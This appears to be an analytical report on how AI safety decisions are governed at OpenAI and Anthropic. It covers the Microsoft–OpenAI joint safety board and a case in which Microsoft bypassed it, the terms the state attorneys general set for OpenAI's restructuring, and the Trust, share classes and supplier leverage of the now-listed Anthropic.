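On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach of OpenAI's charitable trust, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted.

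### A safety check shared with an investor

The joint committee that Altman described to his directors was the Deployment Safety Board, the closest Microsoft came to having power over the safety of OpenAI's models. In a paper for the British government's AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a joint review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Staff prepared files for the board on the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Microsoft said the process began in 2021 and that the companies had used it for several models, including GPT-4. After the joint review, Microsoft separately reviewed its own products.

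This goes well beyond ordinary information rights, because a strategic investor could examine a model's risks before its public release and had the technical staff to understand them. But in its description of the process, Microsoft gives no voting rule and does not say whether either company could block a release if the other disagreed. The board may have had the power to veto a release, or it may have relied on both companies wanting to agree.

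In the best-documented failure, Microsoft itself bypassed the safety board's review. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that Bing had run "a small flight" with an early version of the model and that the board had approved the test only afterwards (Roose 2024). Kokotajlo also said that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely and did nothing to stop a wider launch. According to Hagey's reporting, Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test.

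OpenAI warned Microsoft that the early model could give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, but Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. The chatbot soon became notorious for telling users that it wanted to be human. A Microsoft spokesman said that a predecessor of the safety board had approved its first GPT-4 release, so in that case the companies seem to have followed the procedure and still launched a badly behaved product.

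Pressure to skip a review could also come from within OpenAI. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. She said this was untrue, Futurism reported. According to AI Directory, she checked with the company's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's, and made sure the model went through the review.

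These cases show a weakness in giving a safety check to a strategic investor. Microsoft had the expertise to review GPT-4, but it was also in a hurry to put the model into Bing and win users from Google, and in India it did not wait for the joint board's permission. A joint board can restrain one partner when the other is cautious, but it offers little protection when both want to launch.

### The price of new money

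The new directors gave Microsoft its observer seat after the crisis. Microsoft gave it up in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the partnership. By then OpenAI needed far more money than Microsoft alone was likely to supply, and new investors were asking OpenAI to change its corporate form.

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. Investors could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a for-profit company and remove the cap on their returns within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, and disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. These conditions were very effective because OpenAI could not easily replace such sums. The conditions that became public concerned ownership and profit, and none of them required a safety test, an outside audit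 or a stronger safety committee.

OpenAI's original plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, both supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the plan. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. In April 2025, a coalition of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the petition contained "serious misconceptions". By then, after pressure from both states, OpenAI had changed its plan and agreed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the non-profit's control.

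The states let the revised plan go ahead in October 2025, after obtaining commitments that looked very different from the investors' conditions:

| | Investors | California and Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Shares with no cap on returns | Fair financial treatment of the non-profit |
| Control | A for-profit company by a set date | The non-profit alone appoints directors and can remove them |
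| Safety | No condition made public | On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission |
| Leverage | Withdraw or reduce funding | Oppose the deal |

The most important safety term lets the Safety and Security Committee, a group of the non-profit's directors, require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same papers as its directors. These terms appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

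The committee already had the power to halt a release before the states intervened. The Californian agreement traces this authority to a decision by the non-profit's board in September 2024 and says the committee "has and will continue to have" it. The states made the power harder to remove. OpenAI must sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over safety matters, and must warn California before changing the committee's authority in any important way. It must also give 21 days' notice before the non-profit consents to a change of control or of mission. California's attorney general can hire experts at the non-profit's expense to review such changes, and a San Francisco court will settle disputes.

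Investors also benefited from the deal. Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, while the non-profit got 26%. Microsoft also gained rights to OpenAI's technology after AGI, rights that its first agreements had excluded. Its licence has since become non-exclusive, and OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider, so Microsoft probably has less power over OpenAI's computing supply than it had in 2023.

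The attorneys general did not face the competition that weakens any one fund's demands, because OpenAI could not switch to a more lenient attorney general without moving its business. California also made OpenAI promise to keep its headquarters in the state, subject to its directors' legal duties.

It is less certain that the committee will use its power. Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, told LAist that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the terms were stronger than earlier proposals. But most of the non-profit's directors also sit on the company's board, and she thought it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone he designates still ordinarily decides whether to release a model, so the committee has to be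 willing to overrule him.

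## Does Anthropic's structure keep safety decisions out of investors' hands?

Anthropic's structure gives investors very little formal say over safety. It is a for-profit company with no non-profit above it, unlike OpenAI, whose safety committee belongs to a non-profit that controls the business. A group of outside trustees chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and the founders can outvote all other shareholders on nearly everything else. Since the listing in November 2026, outside shareholders have been unable to replace a director or pass a resolution unless the founders or the trustees agree. This limits shareholders who want more caution as much as those who want less. However, the companies that supply Anthropic's computing power have other ways to press it.

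### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes that benefit as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

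Delaware law does not say how much weight each interest should get. Under section 365 of the state's corporation law, directors meet the duty if they inform themselves, have no personal stake in the decision, and do not choose something that no sensible person would approve. This protects a board well against angry investors if it delays a model for safety reasons, and almost as well against worried investors if it releases the model after a proper discussion.

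Only stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance. Under section 367, they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's listing made this threshold much easier to meet. At the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 2% of the company was worth about $19 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,000 shares at the offer price. Members of the public harmed by a model cannot sue the directors under this duty, though they may have other claims.

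The PBC form probably helps most when somebody offers a very high price for the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong owner, but the price was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a PBC could have weighed the public's interest too.

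### The Trust as designed in 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that being a public benefit corporation allows its directors to consider the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public. To address this, it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust received a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the directors.

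Anthropic argued that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it does them, but the general public cannot, and that AI might do the public unusually great harm. It expected the trustees to make sure that the company's leaders tested new models for catastrophic risks and protected the models from hackers working for foreign states, even if that meant a rival launched first. It did not expect the trustees to interfere in everyday business.

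*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by three lawyers who worked on the design (Morley, Berger and Simmerman), describes how the trust works. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The trustees receive advance notice of certain major actions and can request information, though Anthropic may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. The trust has a purpose instead of the beneficiaries who, in an ordinary trust, can take bad trustees to court. Its agreement therefore lets Anthropic enforce it, along with groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

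The Trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, and then three. The trustees were slow to use this power. They were due to elect their first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the appointment of Jay Kreps, a software executive, until May 2024. They gained the right to a majority in November 2024, but Anthropic did not announce that Trust-appointed directors made up a majority until April 2026. By then the board had seven seats. One commenter on Stein-Perlman (2024), *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, who had read the charter, believed that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had stayed in a seat that passed to the Trust in 2024. If so, the trustees left a founder in a seat they could have given to an outsider.

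### Could stockholders overrule the Trust?

Stein-Perlman worried about what Anthropic called a failsafe, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. In 2023 Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement or say what percentages were required, and Stein-Perlman suspected that it was keeping the terms private because they were weak. Stein-Perlman also argued that stockholders might never need to use the failsafe, because trustees who knew of it might avoid upsetting them.

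The company's charter, which Delaware supplies on request, was somewhat reassuring. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, changing the Trust's rights required 75% of the general votes until November 2025 and 85% after that. Alternatively, the founders, the earliest investors and the later investors could approve the change in three separate votes. Both routes also required approval from 75% of the board. On a board of five that meant four directors, so once the Trust had elected three, at least two of those three would have to agree. Amazon and Google could not help reach the shareholder threshold because their shares carried no votes.

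*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the charter contained no way for other shareholders to override the Trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent. But the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, both still unpublished, could contain an override. The voting agreement might also limit the Trust's choice of directors.

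The October prospectus appears to give insiders the power to override the Trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the founders and employees can do so together. Non-founder employees receive Class E stock, which lets them vote on a few matters, including certain choices by the Trust. This arrangement protects the Trust from outside investors better than the original failsafe did, but it gives less protection when the trustees want to restrain the founders but the employees disagree.

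### A vote count after the listing

Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion Class A shares to the public at $83 each and completed the sale on 20 November. The votes for its seven directors now divide as follows:

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | The Trust's four seats | The other three seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | None | Elects them | No vote |
| F | The founders' company | None | No vote | 50.1% |
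| A | Ordinary investors and founders | Yes | No vote | 49.9% |
| N | Strategic partners | Yes | No vote | No vote |
| E | Employees | None | Certain choices only | No vote |

Even if all outside shareholders agreed, they could not replace a director on their own. Their votes do not count for the Trust's seats, so they would have to persuade three of the four current trustees. For the other seats, the founders' single Class F share outvotes all the Class A shares combined.

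Each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together these shares probably make up about a seventh of the class, which would leave outsiders with roughly 43% of the vote rather than 49.9%. Amazon and Google together own 28% of the company, but their Class N shares carry no votes.

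The outsiders' best hope is a disagreement among the founders. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so four of the seven would have to change sides. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and the outsiders would win easily. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders at the company has stayed below three for 90 days. Even then, the Trust would keep its four seats, and according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to replace them.

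Shareholders who want more safety cannot outvote the founders either. If every outside holder of Class A stock supported a resolution calling for an independent audit before each release, and the founders opposed it, the resolution would lose by about 57% to 43%. On the day Anthropic listed, Moskovitz called on it to slow down, but he cannot force it to do so with votes, just as a hedge fund cannot force it to speed up. The founders may well find Moskovitz's arguments more appealing than a hedge fund's, but they are free to ignore them.

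Investors had a little more power before the listing. From 2023, those who invested in Anthropic's third large funding round or in later rounds elected one director, most recently Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. An earlier charter required either that director's approval or the support of 61% of the board for decisions on an unpublished list. Investors lost their separate seat when Anthropic listed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister, Daniela Amodei, hold two of the three seats that the founders control. Anthropic had asked its shareholders to approve the founders' voting power, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. They evidently agreed, perhaps because a listing would let them sell their shares.

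### Three decisions in 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened Anthropic's sales to defence contractors. Reuters reported in March that some investors were urging Anthropic to calm the dispute, and that Dario Amodei had discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amodei apologised for the tone of a leaked memo, but Anthropic kept both limits and sued the government.

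This is the best evidence that Anthropic can resist its investors when a safety policy costs money. However, the investors reportedly wanted Anthropic to calm the dispute, which is a milder request than asking it to give up the limits. They also had little leverage, since Anthropic could easily raise money elsewhere.

In February, during the same dispute, Anthropic dropped a promise that might have cost it far more. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause work on a model if its safeguards fell behind the model's capabilities, but the new version no longer committed it to pause alone. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

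Anthropic's policy required the board to consult the Trust before approving such a change, but the trustees' advice is not public. The Trust had apparently chosen three of the six directors then in office, so its appointees could have seriously resisted the change. There is no public evidence that investors asked for it, and competition from other labs is enough to explain it. Anthropic's structure gives the board some protection from shareholders but does not protect it from competitive pressure.

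On 30 November, ten days after the share sale closed, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. It went further than Mowshowitz had expected a month earlier, when he concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

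It is not publicly known whether the trustees or any investor had a part in the delay. The founders did not need shareholders' permission, and shareholders could not have voted to stop them. But the delay was a fairly easy test of the structure. Smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Fortune reported that the shares were about 45% above their offer price on 4 December, so investors do not seem to have been very worried.

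### Trustees or founders?

Anthropic says its structure lets it give up profit for its mission. It warned buyers of its shares that its decisions "may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests", according to a Reuters story reproduced in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). It pointed out that it had restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and had never developed image or video generators. The Mythos decision is the better example because Anthropic skipped the generators to save computing power for research and safety, and a company short of computing power might have done the same for purely commercial reasons.

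Scholars doubt that outsiders could tell whether Anthropic was keeping its promise. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when public benefit "becomes costly". She asked whether Anthropic would loosen its safeguards if it began losing customers to Chinese models that answer almost anything. Public benefit is much harder to measure than profit. Delaware requires a PBC to report to stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the PBC's own board chooses the standards for measuring it.

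Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He noted that the founders had helped choose the first trustees, which might preserve the mission or compromise the trustees' independence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that one later trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees who might want a job at Anthropic have a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar had been lenient with the company. Daniela Amodei also sits on the board committee that receives advance notice of new trustees.

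The trustees' expertise has changed too. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, was one of the first five but left in April 2024. The current four are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz described the Trust as a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The trustees can hire advisers, and people without ties to the AI industry may be more willing to oppose it. But they will find it harder than an alignment researcher would to dispute the founders' technical judgement that a model is safe.

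The trustees cannot halt a release themselves. Anthropic's prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They can advise and can replace directors who ignore them. Frazier had not seen an explicit rule giving even the board the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely. The Trust has more formal power than this suggests, because its four directors are a majority of the board and could dismiss Dario Amodei. But Mowshowitz is probably right about how a real confrontation would end. OpenAI's directors also had the power to dismiss their chief executive, and they lost when the staff sided with him. Anthropic's founders manage the staff and may be able to overrule the Trust with the employees' votes.

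### What suppliers can still do

Suppliers can pressure Anthropic without any votes. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of Class N shares to seven technology companies, five of which already supplied it with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Suppliers' contracts also govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses rent payments. Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

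If Anthropic held back a new model for six months because the model had failed a safety test, its revenue would probably grow more slowly, and the company might miss a target and lose access to some of Google's money. This could happen without Google expressing any view on safety. Anthropic's managers would know about the target when they decided how long to wait.

Anthropic can resist this pressure for now. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the November share sales, more than the $70.7 billion of spending commitments due in the year from 30 September. Google's purchase of $10 billion in shares also turned part of its conditional funding into cash, leaving only $10 billion still conditional by Zinner's count. Zinner cautioned that the suppliers' contractual rights do not show that any of them has pressured Anthropic. Over the longer term, though, Anthropic's commitments come to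 roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. It will need fast-growing revenue or new investment to pay for them, so a long pause would become harder to afford as they came due.
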